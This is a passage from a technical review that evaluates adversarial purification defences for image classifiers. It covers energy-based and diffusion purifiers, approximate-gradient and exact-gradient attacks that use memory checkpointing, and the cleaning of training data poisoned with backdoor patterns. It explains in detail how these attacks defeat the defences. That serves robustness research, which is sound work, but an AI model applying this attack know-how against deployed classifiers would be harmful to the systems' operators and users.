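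In most of these cases, the designers used attacks that had no gradient through the defence, or only a noisy or damaged one, and took the attacks' failure as evidence of robustness. AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, sometimes made this worse because it returns the original image if its attack fails or if the classifier already gets the image wrong. Researchers who ran it on a robust classifier and passed the results to a purifier were therefore testing mostly unattacked images.

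Croce and colleagues recommend passing the highest-loss perturbation on instead, even if it did not fool the classifier. They also advise using gradient-free attacks, trying several substitutes for BPDA, and averaging over the noise or fixing it during each update. Above all, they recommend attacking the full defence directly whenever possible, as Tramèr and colleagues had done two years earlier.

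*Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* tested the noise-removing defence in the table with BPDA and EOT, as Hill and colleagues did for theirs, and reported 69.7% robust accuracy. But the purifier takes only ten steps, all differentiable, so the attack did not need to approximate its gradient with the identity. Croce and colleagues differentiated through the steps, averaged over 200 draws of noise and reduced the accuracy to 33.7% in ten updates. Some of the drop may come from the extra averaging, but the result was strong evidence that BPDA with EOT could greatly overestimate a purifier's robustness.

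Approximate gradients remain in use. In February 2026, Hoang and colleagues tested a new purifier with BPDA, using up to 200 updates to compensate for the approximation. In November, Lin and colleagues differentiated exactly through every denoising step and used BPDA only for JPEG compression, which the identity function approximates reasonably well.

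## Reported robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Energy-based purifiers have kept about 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 40% on ImageNet under adaptive attacks with approximate gradients, though the ImageNet attacks had a smaller perturbation budget. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 bound proved very loose when an attack with exact gradients later reduced a retrained version of the purifier to about 6% accuracy.

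### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

In *Stochastic Security*, Hill and colleagues defended a Wide ResNet, a common type of convolutional classifier, trained only on unattacked photographs. They trained the energy network separately on the same photographs without labels.

With 1,500 Langevin steps and 150 replicates per image, Hill and colleagues reported a natural accuracy of 84.1%. Accuracy fell to 78.9% when the attacker computed perturbations against the classifier alone, and to 54.9% under BPDA with EOT, which they ran from five random starts on all 10,000 test images. The second attacker ran the purifier while searching for a perturbation, without differentiating through it, and this alone lowered accuracy by another 24 points.

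Hill and colleagues also tested whether more computation would strengthen the attack. On 1,000 test images, they ran it for 1,000 updates instead of 50, with 20 purifier runs per update instead of 15. Most successes came in the first 50 updates, and a few more came in the next few hundred. Extra purifier runs stopped helping at around 20 to 30 per update. They concluded that 54.9% was close to the true accuracy of the averaged classifier under this attack.

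That is a fair conclusion about this attack, but the checks give little evidence about better ones. They varied how long the attacker searched and how many gradients were averaged, but every version computed gradients by treating the purifier as the identity function. Averaging reduces the random error in a gradient, but not the error from that approximation.

Du and colleagues repeated the approximate attack on 510 images, with 100 updates and 20 runs per update. The original purifier kept 53.5% accuracy, which agrees with the published 54.9% because sampling error is about two points with so few images. Their smooth retrained version kept 49.8%, which is somewhat lower but close enough to show that retraining had not ruined the defence before they attacked it with exact gradients.

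The purifier in *EBM Life Cycle*, which Hill and colleagues trained for mid-run sampling, had 56.7% robust accuracy on 5,000 test images with the same budget and number of Langevin steps. Its natural accuracy was only 79%, so the attack succeeded on 28% of the images that the defence could otherwise classify correctly, compared with 35% for the 2021 purifier. But robust accuracy rose by less than two points, and the published procedure for the 2022 attack uses one random start instead of five, which makes it slightly weaker. The main advance was a training method that also worked on ImageNet.

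### l2 perturbations, house numbers and 100 classes

Hill and colleagues also compared the 2021 purifier, at different budgets, with the standard adversarially trained classifier from Mądry and colleagues and with one trained by semi-supervised adversarial training, which adds unlabelled images to the training set. Under l-infinity attacks, the purifier did better than the standard classifier for a range of medium-sized budgets, but worse than the semi-supervised one. Under l2 attacks, it did better than both, and much better than the standard classifier at medium and large budgets.

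However, both classifiers had been trained against l-infinity perturbations, which Hill and colleagues give as a likely reason for the result. The comparison suggests that a purifier is less specialised, but Hill and colleagues did not test a classifier trained on l2 perturbations, which an operator worried about l2 attacks would use. Du and colleagues later measured 73.1% robust accuracy for their smooth purifier at the usual l2 budget of 0.5, again with approximate gradients.

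*Stochastic Security* also reports results on two more datasets of small images, both at 8/255 with the CIFAR-10 settings. On SVHN, which contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, natural accuracy was 92.2% and robust accuracy was 67.6%. Digits differ in large, simple shapes, which probably survive 1,500 noisy steps better than the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but are divided into 100 classes, many of them similar. Natural accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 51.7%, which also limits robust accuracy. Hill and colleagues suggest that keeping images more stable during sampling would help most on tasks like this, where the label depends on precise details.

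### ImageNet at half the usual budget

*EBM Life Cycle* presents the first energy-based defence on ImageNet. Hill and colleagues purified each 224 × 224 image with 200 Langevin steps and classified it with an existing EfficientNet-B7. Natural accuracy was 68.4% on 10,000 test images. Robust accuracy was 41.8% against a BPDA attack with EOT that used 50 updates and a perturbation budget of 2/255.

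The usual ImageNet budget is 4/255. Every perturbation that fits within 2/255 also fits within 4/255, so accuracy cannot be higher at the larger budget, and how much it falls, if at all, depends on the classifier. In the weighted-sum example, doubling the budget doubles the largest shift an attacker can cause, so an image classified correctly by only a small margin under attack at 2/255 would be misclassified at 4/255. The 41.8%, measured at 2/255, therefore cannot be ranked against results at 4/255. Hill and colleagues describe their defense's robustness as comparable with adversarial training, though not yet equal to that of the best adversarially trained classifiers.

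Hill and colleagues also ran a heavier attack on 1,600 images, with 200 updates and 32 purifier runs per update, and scored the results with 64 replicates. Robust accuracy was 38%. They call this consistent with the main result, but the difference of almost four points is about three times the sampling error, so the extra computation probably found more adversarial perturbations, which makes 38% the better estimate.

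The heavier attack still relies on the identity approximation. Du and colleagues used exact gradients on ImageNet, but only against a diffusion purifier, so they did not test the energy-based result. The CIFAR-10 results give little reason to expect it to hold up against exact gradients. If anything, the 200-step chain used on ImageNet should be easier to differentiate through than the 1,500-step chain used on CIFAR-10.

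### The comparison with adversarial training

Hill and colleagues presented their CIFAR-10 results alongside those of adversarially trained classifiers from 2018 and 2019. One of these was trained with TRADES, a method that balances accuracy on unattacked images against stability under attack.

| Defence on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Attack | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based purifier, 2021 | BPDA with EOT | 84.1% | 54.9% |
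| Energy-based purifier, 2022 | BPDA with EOT | 79% | 56.7% |
| Standard adversarial training | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | PGD | 84.9% | 56.4% |
| Semi-supervised adversarial training | PGD | 89.7% | 62.5% |

By these numbers, purification did better than the standard method, about as well as TRADES, and worse than semi-supervised training. Hill and colleagues concluded that they had solved the long-standing problem of securing an ordinary classifier after it has been trained.

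The purifiers faced weaker attacks than the adversarially trained classifiers. An adversarially trained classifier is a single network, so PGD uses its exact gradient, whereas attacks on the purifiers used an approximate one. All the figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, but those for adversarial training are likely to be much closer to the true values, so the table favours purification. Its apparent nine-point lead over standard adversarial training depends on this difference in attack strength.

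The adversarial training figures are also old. By 2024, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard had passed 70% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255. The energy-based results would now be well below that even if they had held up against attacks that use exact gradients.

An operator who could not retrain a classifier might still have accepted that gap, but at 6% robust accuracy the purifier offers almost no protection against an attacker who has access to the whole system.

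### Who pays for the computation

Purification moves most of a defence's computation from training to use, because every replicate of every image takes 1,500 Langevin steps. Hill and colleagues used a small energy network to reduce the time this takes. One PGD update against their large classifier takes about 30 times as long as one Langevin step, so a single purification takes about as long as 50 PGD updates. They point out that the defence can therefore clean images about as fast as an attacker using only the classifier can produce them. This assumes one purification per image, but the published accuracy relies on 150, which take as long as 7,500 PGD updates, or about 20 seconds per image on their graphics card.

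An adaptive attacker uses more computation per image than the operator, but not by a large factor. At the same speed, the 750 purifications in one 50-update attack take about 100 seconds, or eight minutes for all five random starts. The attacker also uses computation only on the images under attack, while the operator has to purify every image. If one image in a thousand is adversarial, the operator spends more than five hours of computation on the thousand images, and the attacker spends at most eight minutes on the adversarial one.

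The operator can divide the replicates among many processors, as Hill and colleagues suggest. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. Using fewer replicates reduces the computation but causes more random errors.

The heavy computation involved also limits how well researchers can test these defences. Hill and colleagues called the heavier ImageNet attack infeasible as a routine test. Small samples remain common. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a diffusion purifier, measures natural accuracy on whole test sets but robust accuracy on only 512 images, because adaptive attacks take so much computation. With samples that small, a difference of a percentage point or two between purifiers is weak evidence that one is more robust.

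### Attackers who ignore the purifier

The purifiers do much better against an attacker who never runs them. In the test by Hill and colleagues, the defence mislabelled about 21% of images attacked this way and about 16% of unattacked images, so the perturbation accounts for only about a quarter of the errors on attacked images.

Crum and colleagues tested their five energy functions mostly against this kind of attacker, using 1,000 images and budgets of up to 11/255. Besides accuracy, they measured calibration, which is how well a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. To measure calibration error, they grouped purified images by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

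The calibration error fell gradually as the number of Langevin steps per weight update in training rose from 50 to 200. This helps an operator who sends doubtful images to a person, because confidence then better indicates which images are doubtful. However, Crum and colleagues estimated that training with 450 steps per update would take more than three days on one data-centre graphics card, even for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10. They measured calibration only under attacks on the classifier alone, so an adaptive attacker might still produce confident errors.

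Some attackers really do have to act without seeing the purifier's output, and the clearest case comes before the classifier exists.

### Cleaning poisoned training images

In data poisoning, an attacker makes small, hard-to-see changes to some of a classifier's training images and leaves their labels correct. *PureEBM* (Pooladzandi, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposed cleaning the whole training set with an energy-based purifier and then training the classifier as usual. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to diffusion models.

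One of the attacks tested, Narcissus, adds a faint pattern to training images of a single class. A classifier trained on these images learns to associate the pattern with that class, so the attacker can later add the pattern to any image to get that label. Another attack, Gradient Matching, changes training images so that the trained classifier mislabels one particular test image, which the attacker does not have to change.

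Cleaning a training set is in several ways easier than protecting a finished classifier. The attacker must commit to the poisoned images before training and cannot keep adjusting them until one works. The classifier also learns from purified images, so it can adapt to the small changes that purification makes. Purification happens only before training, so new images keep all their detail and labelling them takes no extra time.

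These differences probably explain why 150 Langevin steps were enough, a tenth of the number used in *Stochastic Security*. Pooladzandi and colleagues tracked the distance between images during sampling and found that after about 150 steps, a purified image was closer to the clean original than to the poisoned version it started from. Further steps mainly removed detail that the classifier needed.

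When 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images contained Narcissus patterns, the attack succeeded on an average of 44% of test images. Energy-based purification reduced this to 1.4%, while natural accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 92.9%. Purification also reduced the success rate of Gradient Matching attacks from 44% to 1%. The energy network was trained on small ImageNet images, so its training data did not include the images it purified.

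But ordinary JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make image files smaller, did almost as well on CIFAR-10. Bhat and colleagues included it as a baseline and chose the compression level for each test. The table shows how often the Narcissus pattern worked.

| Training set | No defence | JPEG | Energy-based | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% poisoned | 44.0% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
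| CINIC-10, 1% poisoned | 62.1% | 18.9% | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% poisoned | 96.3% | 17.0% | 52.5% | 6.4% |

The energy-based purifier was clearly better than JPEG on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with downsized ImageNet images. It was much worse when the attacker poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, or every image in one class. The classifier then has no clean examples of that class to learn from, and even a weak remnant of the pattern reliably predicts the label, so removing most of the perturbation from each image is not enough.

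The purifier also worked when Bhat and colleagues trained the energy network on unrelated pictures, such as flowers or faces. They present this as a strength, and it is one for an operator without clean data. It also suggests that removing these poisons does not require much knowledge of what the images show. Filtering out fine patterns that are rare in any kind of photograph may be enough, which would explain why JPEG does so well.

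Both papers report that poisoned images have clearly higher energy than clean ones, whereas Hill and colleagues found only a marginal difference for images attacked at classification time. The studies used different energy networks and different perturbations, and either could explain the discrepancy. Bhat and colleagues used the higher energy of poisoned images to purify only the highest-energy half of the training set, which preserved more natural accuracy in some of their tests with stronger poisons.

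Purification takes modest computing time because the operator cleans each training set only once. Purifying CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes on a specialised Google processor, compared with about an hour to train the classifier. The diffusion version took 70 minutes.

Bhat and colleagues also let the attacker use the purifier. They placed the energy network, with 50 Langevin steps, inside the procedure that creates Narcissus patterns and computed gradients through it. In the most effective variant, the new pattern worked on 47% of test images without a defence, up from 31% for the ordinary one, but on only 1.3% after purification. This is encouraging because the attacker's gradients were evidently good enough to improve the pattern. But the test covered only three of the ten classes, and the attacker optimised through 50 steps while the defence used 150. In another variant, which also included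 the purifier when training the attacker's stand-in classifier, the pattern worked on just 3% of images even without a defence. The optimisation had failed, so the low success rate after purification is not evidence of robustness.

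## Exact gradients through every purification step

In May 2026, Du and colleagues attacked an energy-based purifier by differentiating the loss through all 1,500 Langevin steps. Accuracy on 510 CIFAR-10 images fell to 6.08%, compared with 49.8% under BPDA, which approximates the purifier's derivative. The second author, Mitch Hill, had co-designed the original defence in *Stochastic Security*. The attack, called MEFA (memory-efficient full-gradient attack), goes back to Du's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Robust Evaluation Framework On Adversarial Purification*.

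Du and colleagues broke a version of the original purifier that they had retrained with a different activation function. They had to change the activation function because the original purifier's exact gradient is no better than BPDA's.

### The derivative of one Langevin step

A Langevin step turns the image xₖ into

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (τ²/2) ∇U(xₖ) + τ ξₖ

The attacker needs to know how xₖ₊₁ responds to a tiny change in xₖ. The first term changes by exactly the same amount, which contributes the identity matrix I. The second changes because the slope of the energy differs from place to place. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of U, describes this: its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along colour value i changes as colour value j changes. The noise does not depend on the image, so the third term contributes nothing. The Jacobian of the step is therefore

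Jₖ = I − (τ²/2) H(xₖ)

In the quadratic valley, H is the curvature h. With τ = 0.01, the Jacobian is 1 − 0.00005h, and each step multiplies a perturbation by this factor.

Now let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to xₖ₊₁. By the chain rule, and because the Hessian is symmetric, the gradient with respect to xₖ is

g − (τ²/2) H(xₖ) g

A program can compute the product H(xₖ)g without writing out H. It takes the dot product of ∇U(xₖ) and g, then differentiates the result with respect to xₖ while holding g fixed. The attacker starts with the classifier's gradient at the purified image and works backward from the last purification step, repeating this calculation 1,500 times.

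A small programming mistake can ruin the attack. Differentiation software normally treats a computed gradient as a constant unless the programmer explicitly asks for second derivatives. Kassis and colleagues found that earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers that use a gradient to guide their steps had missed part of the derivative this way. Every step of an energy-based purifier contains a gradient, so the same mistake would drop the Hessian term from every step. Each step would then pass g back unchanged, and the attacker would be running BPDA with the identity while believing the gradient was exact.

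### Trading time for memory

Computing H(xₖ)g requires the energy network's intermediate results at xₖ, and ordinary backpropagation stores them for every step. Du and colleagues could not go beyond 150 steps when they attacked a single CIFAR-10 image this way on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

Checkpointing solves this by discarding most intermediate results and recomputing them when the backward pass needs them. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, adapted the idea from older work on automatic differentiation. They divide a network of n layers into about √n segments, store only the output of each segment, and rerun one segment at a time during the backward pass. This takes one extra forward pass. In their tests, it cut the memory needed to train a 1,000-layer image classifier from 48 GB to 7 GB.

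Du and colleagues make every Langevin step its own segment. One attack update works as follows:

1. Run the purifier forwards. After each step, copy the image and the noise draw to the computer's ordinary memory, and discard the energy network's intermediate results.
2. Classify the purified images from 20 runs, average their logits, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each purified image.
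3. Load the stored image and noise from the last step, and recompute that step alone with differentiation switched on.
4. Apply the chain rule to move the gradient back by one step, discard the recomputed results, and continue with the step before.
5. When the gradient reaches the incoming image, average it over the 20 runs and make an ordinary PGD update.

The graphics card holds the intermediate results of only one step at a time, so its memory use does not grow with the length of the chain. The stored images take up more room in longer chains, but they are small. At four bytes per colour value, 1,500 images and 1,500 noise draws occupy about 37 MB per run, or some 740 MB for 20 runs. Du and colleagues found that recomputation roughly doubled the running time at chain lengths that both methods could handle.

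The attacker doesn't need to store the noise here, because the Jacobian of a Langevin step depends only on the step's starting image. With longer segments, the attacker would need the noise, since recomputing several steps with different noise would produce a different path. Storing every image also prevents small rounding differences from building up during recomputation. Du and colleagues compared the checkpointed gradients with those from ordinary backpropagation and found that they agreed to within about one part in a million.

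The attack is slow but runs on modest hardware. One experiment on 510 images took 4.5 days on workstations with 12 GB graphics cards.

Limited memory was a weaker reason for using approximate gradients than the earlier evaluations suggest. Checkpointing had been used in deep learning for four years when Hill and colleagues published their defence. Splitting 1,500 steps into about √1,500 segments leaves about 39 steps in each, well below the 150 that fitted on the 16 GB card. For diffusion purifiers, *DiffAttack* (2023) recomputed the chain in segments and handled 1,000 steps with almost constant memory, while an earlier attack could not reach 30. Du and colleagues do not count DiffAttack's gradients as exact, because it adds other terms to the loss and approximates part of the calculation.

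### Flat facets and sharp edges

Checkpointing would not have helped against the original energy-based purifier. Its Leaky ReLU activation leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.05, so its energy surface is made of flat facets joined at sharp edges.

The Hessian is zero within each facet, so the Jacobian of every step is I, and so is the product of all 1,500 Jacobians. The exact gradient therefore equals the one BPDA computes with the identity, and Du and colleagues confirm that the two attacks are equivalent for such a network. Anyone who had run the exact attack in 2021 would have measured about 55% accuracy again and might reasonably have concluded that the defence could withstand exact gradients.

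The purifier's actual effect on a perturbation is quite different from what this derivative implies. If the valley is V-shaped instead of quadratic, with U(x) = 100|x|, each Langevin step with τ = 0.01 moves the image 0.005 towards the middle and adds noise. Suppose the purifier runs from an original image and from an attacked one with the same random numbers. The difference between them stays the same while both are on the same side of the valley, and shrinks by 0.01 per step while they are on opposite sides. A perturbation of 0.03 disappears after three steps on opposite sides, and the noise carries the images across the middle often enough for this to happen quickly. The exact derivative is still 1 at every step, which implies that the purifier removes nothing.

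All the curvature is at the edges, where the derivative does not exist, and a run almost never lands exactly on one. Averaging over many runs does not recover the missing curvature. EOT assumes that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, which can fail when individual runs change in jumps. The averaged classifier F changes almost smoothly with the image because the noise blurs the edges. But the individual gradients, which Athalye and colleagues would call shattered, leave out the jumps, so their average is not the gradient of F.

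To get a usable derivative, Du and colleagues trained a new energy network with the same structure but a rounded activation, which they call SoftLeakyReLU:

s(x) = (1 − a)x + a√(x² + e²) − ae, with a = 0.49 and e = 0.01

Its slope rises from 0.02 for large negative inputs, through 0.51 at zero, to 1 for large positive ones. About 90% of this change happens for inputs between −0.02 and 0.02. The output never differs by more than 0.005 from that of a sharp-cornered function with the same outer slopes. The second derivative, however, is now

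s″(x) = ae² / (x² + e²)^(3/2)

which equals 49 at zero and is positive everywhere. The energy surface has nearly the same kind of shape as before, but its Hessian now registers the bends.

Du and colleagues also suggest that gradients vanish in the original network because five Leaky ReLU layers could multiply them by 0.05⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷. This explanation is poor because it applies only to paths on which all five inputs are negative, and on those paths the rounded activation shrinks the gradient even more, multiplying it by about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Second derivatives explain the difference between the two networks much better. In 2021, Hill and colleagues had suspected that second derivatives might obstruct attacks on Langevin defences, but in the smooth purifier they provide the gradient information that the attacker had lacked.

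### Putting the budget where sampling leaves it alone

In the two-pixel example, the exact gradient favoured the flat direction, where sampling leaves a change almost intact. The advantage grows when steep directions outnumber flat ones. Suppose the classifier's loss rises equally fast along 100 directions in image space, four with a curvature of 1 and 96 with a curvature of 100.

Under an l2 budget, an attacker who uses the identity changes the image equally in all 100 directions, and the purifier erases almost all of the perturbation. An attacker who follows the exact gradient puts nearly the whole budget into the four flat directions. After purification, the second attacker's perturbation raises the loss about five times as much as the first's.

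Running BPDA for longer would not close the gap in this example. Each update adds the same mixture of useful and useless changes, and once the perturbation reaches the budget, the projection shrinks both by the same factor. This may explain why Hill and colleagues gained so little when they extended their attack from 50 updates to 1,000.

An attacker can exploit perturbations that sampling enlarges, as well as those that survive it. Sampling enlarges a perturbation where the energy curves downwards, as at a saddle point between a low-energy region of cat images and one of dog images. An attacker with exact gradients can look for a small change that starts the chain slightly closer to the dog region, and sampling will then move the image the rest of the way. BPDA with the identity can find such a change only by luck.

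Kassis and colleagues prove that an attack with exact gradients through a diffusion purifier acts on the purifier as well as the classifier, and steers the purifier towards images that the classifier gets wrong. They misleadingly describe this as optimising the purifier's weights, but the attack changes only the images passing through the network. The same weakness applies to Langevin sampling, because its purifier is also a trained network with errors that an attacker can exploit by differentiating through it.

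A perturbation would defeat the defence if it either survived sampling or grew during it, and Du and colleagues do not measure how many of their successful perturbations did each.

### From 49.8% to 6.08%

All experiments used the same 510 CIFAR-10 images and a Wide ResNet classifier that labelled 95.1% of them correctly without a purifier. Each attack made 100 updates and averaged over 20 purifier runs per update. The table gives the accuracy of the smooth purifier, scored with 50 replicates.

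| Attack on the smooth purifier | l-infinity budget 8/255 | l2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| BPDA with EOT | 49.8% | 73.1% |
| Exact gradients with EOT | 6.08% | 41.8% |

Under the l-infinity budget, the defended classifier labelled 431 of the 510 images correctly before any attack, 254 under BPDA and 31 under the attack with exact gradients. BPDA therefore succeeded on about 41% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, and the exact-gradient attack succeeded on about 93%.

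The comparison is well controlled because the purifier, classifier, images, number of updates and number of runs were the same, and only the backward pass differed. Sampling error is about one percentage point at 6% accuracy and two at 50%, far too small to explain the difference. A weak attack can't explain the low figure either, since a stronger one could only lower it further.

The purifier held up better under the l2 budget, which allows a perturbation less than a third as large in l2 norm. Even so, the exact attack succeeded on about half of the images that the defence classified correctly without an attack, compared with about one in seven for BPDA. In *Stochastic Security*, resistance to l2 attacks had looked like a particular strength of energy-based purification. Much of that advantage may also have come from a weak attack, although Du and colleagues tested only one l2 budget and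 did not repeat the comparison with adversarially trained classifiers.

They also did not vary the l-infinity budget, so the purifier might still give useful protection against perturbations of 1/255 or 2/255.

### The purifiers nobody has tested this way

Du and colleagues write that their attack reduced the defence's accuracy from 54.9% to 6.08%, but the two figures come from different networks. The 54.9% is for the original purifier under BPDA, measured on 10,000 images with 150 replicates, and the 6.08% is for the smooth purifier under exact gradients. Better gradients caused the drop from 49.8% to 6.08%.

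They attacked the original purifier only with BPDA, and they leave networks with sharp-cornered activations to future work. Two comparisons on the same 510 images suggest that retraining did not simply produce a worse purifier. Under a version of BPDA that adapts its step size, the smooth purifier had 55.1% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for the original. On unattacked images, it had 84.5%, compared with 81.1%. With a fixed step size, the smooth purifier's 49.8% is lower than the 54.9% published for the original, but Hill and colleagues measured that figure on different images and with more replicates.

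The original is therefore probably vulnerable too, but no one has published a figure for it. The most obvious test would be a transfer attack, which would run the images that defeated the smooth purifier through the original. Du and colleagues saved those images, and at their reported speed of 27 seconds per image, checking all 510 would take about four hours. A stronger test would run the original network forwards and use the rounded activation only on the backward pass. This would still be BPDA, but its substitute would resemble the purifier far more closely than the identity does. An attacker could also skip gradients and estimate from the loss alone which changes help.

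If the original scored much higher than 6% on these tests, its designers would still have to show that the activation's sharp corners made the classifier more robust and not just harder to attack. Until then, an operator should not rely on those corners, because a white-box attacker knows which activation the network uses and can replace it with a smooth one when computing gradients.

The two purifiers from *EBM Life Cycle* also haven't been tested with exact gradients. Hill and colleagues measured their robust accuracy only with BPDA and EOT. Memory should be sufficient for an exact attack on the ImageNet purifier, because it takes only 200 steps and storing every image and noise draw would need about 240 MB per run. The purifier's energy network is based on BigGAN's discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. That design normally uses ReLU, which sets negative inputs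 to zero and is also made of two straight lines. If the purifier kept ReLU, its exact gradient would again equal BPDA's, and a fair test would need a smooth version first.

### The chaos argument after the exact attack

Exact gradients were far more useful to the attacker than BPDA's, with the same noise and the same number of runs averaged. Hill and colleagues had argued that chaotic sampling protects the classifier because an attacker cannot obtain informative gradients through it. If unpredictable paths had been the attacker's main problem, the exact attack should have done worse, because it multiplies 1,500 Jacobians together and is much more exposed to instability than BPDA, which ignores the derivative of the sampling process. Most of the smooth purifier's apparent robustness under BPDA came from treating the purifier as the identity when computing gradients.

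The worry behind the argument is real. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman et al., 2021) studied several systems in which a computer differentiates through many repeated steps, including a simulated walking robot. The robot's loss, averaged over random seeds, changed smoothly with its settings, but the variance of the gradients across individual runs grew exponentially with the number of steps. Averaging N runs reduces the random error only by a factor of √N, so the number of runs needed soon becomes impractical.

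Du and colleagues averaged 20 runs, which reduces random error by a factor of about 4.5. If small differences had grown by 1% per step throughout the 1,500 steps, individual gradients could have been millions of times too large, and averaging 20 of them would have been almost useless. The attack's success suggests that differences grew much more slowly in the smooth purifier, or that they grew this fast in only a minority of runs and images. Metz and colleagues note that their own systems were chaotic only in some regions.

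However, Du and colleagues do not report a Lyapunov exponent for the smooth purifier, so it may not be chaotic at all. Their result shows that 1,500 noisy Langevin steps, in a purifier with natural accuracy as high as the original's, are not enough to spoil gradients. It does not refute the general claim that chaos can spoil them.

A more strongly chaotic purifier would be harder to attack with gradients, but not necessarily more robust. Metz and colleagues point out that one can estimate the gradient of a smoothed loss without differentiating through the system, by randomly shifting the input and recording how the loss changes. The variance of this estimate does not explode with the number of steps, because it depends only on values of the loss. It does grow with the number of inputs, so with 3,072 colour values per image and a slow purifier, such an attack would take a great deal of computation.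 The adversarial perturbations would still exist, however, and an attacker with enough computing power could look for them this way.

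## Purifiers trained by denoising, and diffusion purifiers

A Langevin purifier needs only the score, the direction in which an image becomes more probable. A network can learn the score directly by learning to remove noise from photographs, without an energy function, Langevin sampling or a bank of persistent samples during training. Diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images, learn this way and make better purifiers than energy-based models. Under attacks with exact gradients on CIFAR-10, an energy-based purifier kept 6% accuracy, while a diffusion purifier kept about 42%, down from the 71% its designers had originally reported.

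### Learning the score by removing noise

Take a photograph x and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, which gives a noisy image x̃. Denoising score matching trains a network s, which returns one number per colour value, to minimise the average of

½ ‖ s(x̃) − (x − x̃)/σ² ‖²

over many photographs and noise draws, where the bars stand for l2 size. The same loss can be written as

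(1/2σ⁴) ‖ x̃ + σ² s(x̃) − x ‖²

In this form, x̃ + σ² s(x̃) is the network's estimate of the original photograph, and the loss is the squared error of that estimate.

Many photographs could have produced the same noisy image, so the guess can't always be right. The guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean of all the possible originals, each weighted by its probability given x̃. If we write this mean as E[x | x̃], a perfectly trained network returns

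s(x̃) = ( E[x | x̃] − x̃ ) / σ²

This is exactly the score of the noisy photographs. Their density is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each photograph. The gradient at x̃ of the bump centred on x is the bump's height there multiplied by (x − x̃)/σ². Dividing the sum of these gradients by the density gives the gradient of the log density. It also makes the sum a weighted average of (x − x̃)/σ² over the possible originals, which is the expression above. Hoang and colleagues call this result Tweedie's formula and build a purifier on it.

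Suppose a single pixel is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and its noisy value is 0.4. With σ = 0.1, an original of 0.8 is very unlikely, so the best guess is 0.201 and the score is about −20. With σ = 0.25, there is a 28% chance that the original was 0.8, so the best guess is 0.366 and the score is −0.54. As the noise increases, the score changes from a strong pull towards the nearest plausible image to a weak pull towards a blend of several.

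An ideal EBM trained on the same noisy photographs would have an energy gradient of −s, so s can replace −∇U in a Langevin step. In *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models*, Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) argue that s should work better. Maximum-likelihood training fits the energy function and only indirectly its gradient, so a nearly correct energy may still have a poor gradient. Denoising trains the gradient directly, and removing an adversarial perturbation resembles removing noise.

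Plain score matching, an older method, uses no noise. It minimises the average of ½‖s(x)‖² plus the sum of the derivatives of each output of s with respect to the corresponding colour value. Computing that sum exactly takes a separate backward pass for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, which is far too slow.

Learning the score directly also makes the purifier easier to attack with exact gradients. An attacker has to differentiate an energy network twice, and the second derivative of the original energy-based purifier is zero almost everywhere. With a score network, the attacker needs only the first derivative, which is informative even if the network isn't smooth.

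### Add noise, take a few steps, average

A denoising network learns the score only for images like those in its training, which are photographs with Gaussian noise. An attacked image has a different kind of disturbance. Yoon and colleagues therefore add noise before purifying:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the incoming image.
2. Repeat the update x ← x + α s(x) a few times without adding more noise. The purifier chooses α at each step from how quickly the score changes along its own direction.
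3. Do this ten times with different noise, average the classifier's output probabilities and choose the most probable class.

Yoon and colleagues used deterministic updates because they found that these restored accuracy much faster than Langevin steps. They trained the network on many noise levels, so it can handle an image as its noise gradually disappears.

The added noise hides an adversarial perturbation in each pixel but leaves its overall pattern easy to detect, so the denoising network still has to remove it. The noise is eight times as large as an 8/255 perturbation in any one colour value, and Yoon and colleagues reason that this makes the perturbation negligible. Their argument is weaker for a whole image. If all 3,072 values are added up, each counted as positive or negative according to the sign of the perturbation, a full-budget perturbation shifts the total by about 96, while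 the noise typically shifts it by only 14.

Natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.1%. Accuracy was 80.2% under PGD on the classifier alone and about 70% under BPDA with EOT. Yoon and colleagues also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the loss at 1,280 randomly changed copies of the image. Accuracy under SPSA was 80.8%, so BPDA looked like the strongest attack available.

Without the initial noise, SPSA was instead the stronger attack: accuracy was 47.6% under SPSA and 76.9% under BPDA. A gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one is a standard warning sign of obfuscated gradients. Adding the noise removed this sign, but it may have done so by making SPSA's estimates less reliable.

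The purifier's effect on ordinary image defects also depends on the type of defect. It raised accuracy from 42% to 85% on CIFAR-10 images with artificial noise, but lowered it from 86% to 78% on images with simulated weather such as fog or snow. The purifier works best on noise because it was trained to remove Gaussian noise.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked the purifier with gradients through all its steps. Accuracy was 33.5%, compared with 66.9% in their own run of BPDA, which approximates the gradient. Croce and colleagues had already measured 33.7%, so two groups independently found that about half of the reported robustness came from using the approximate gradient.

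### DiffPure and its many noise levels

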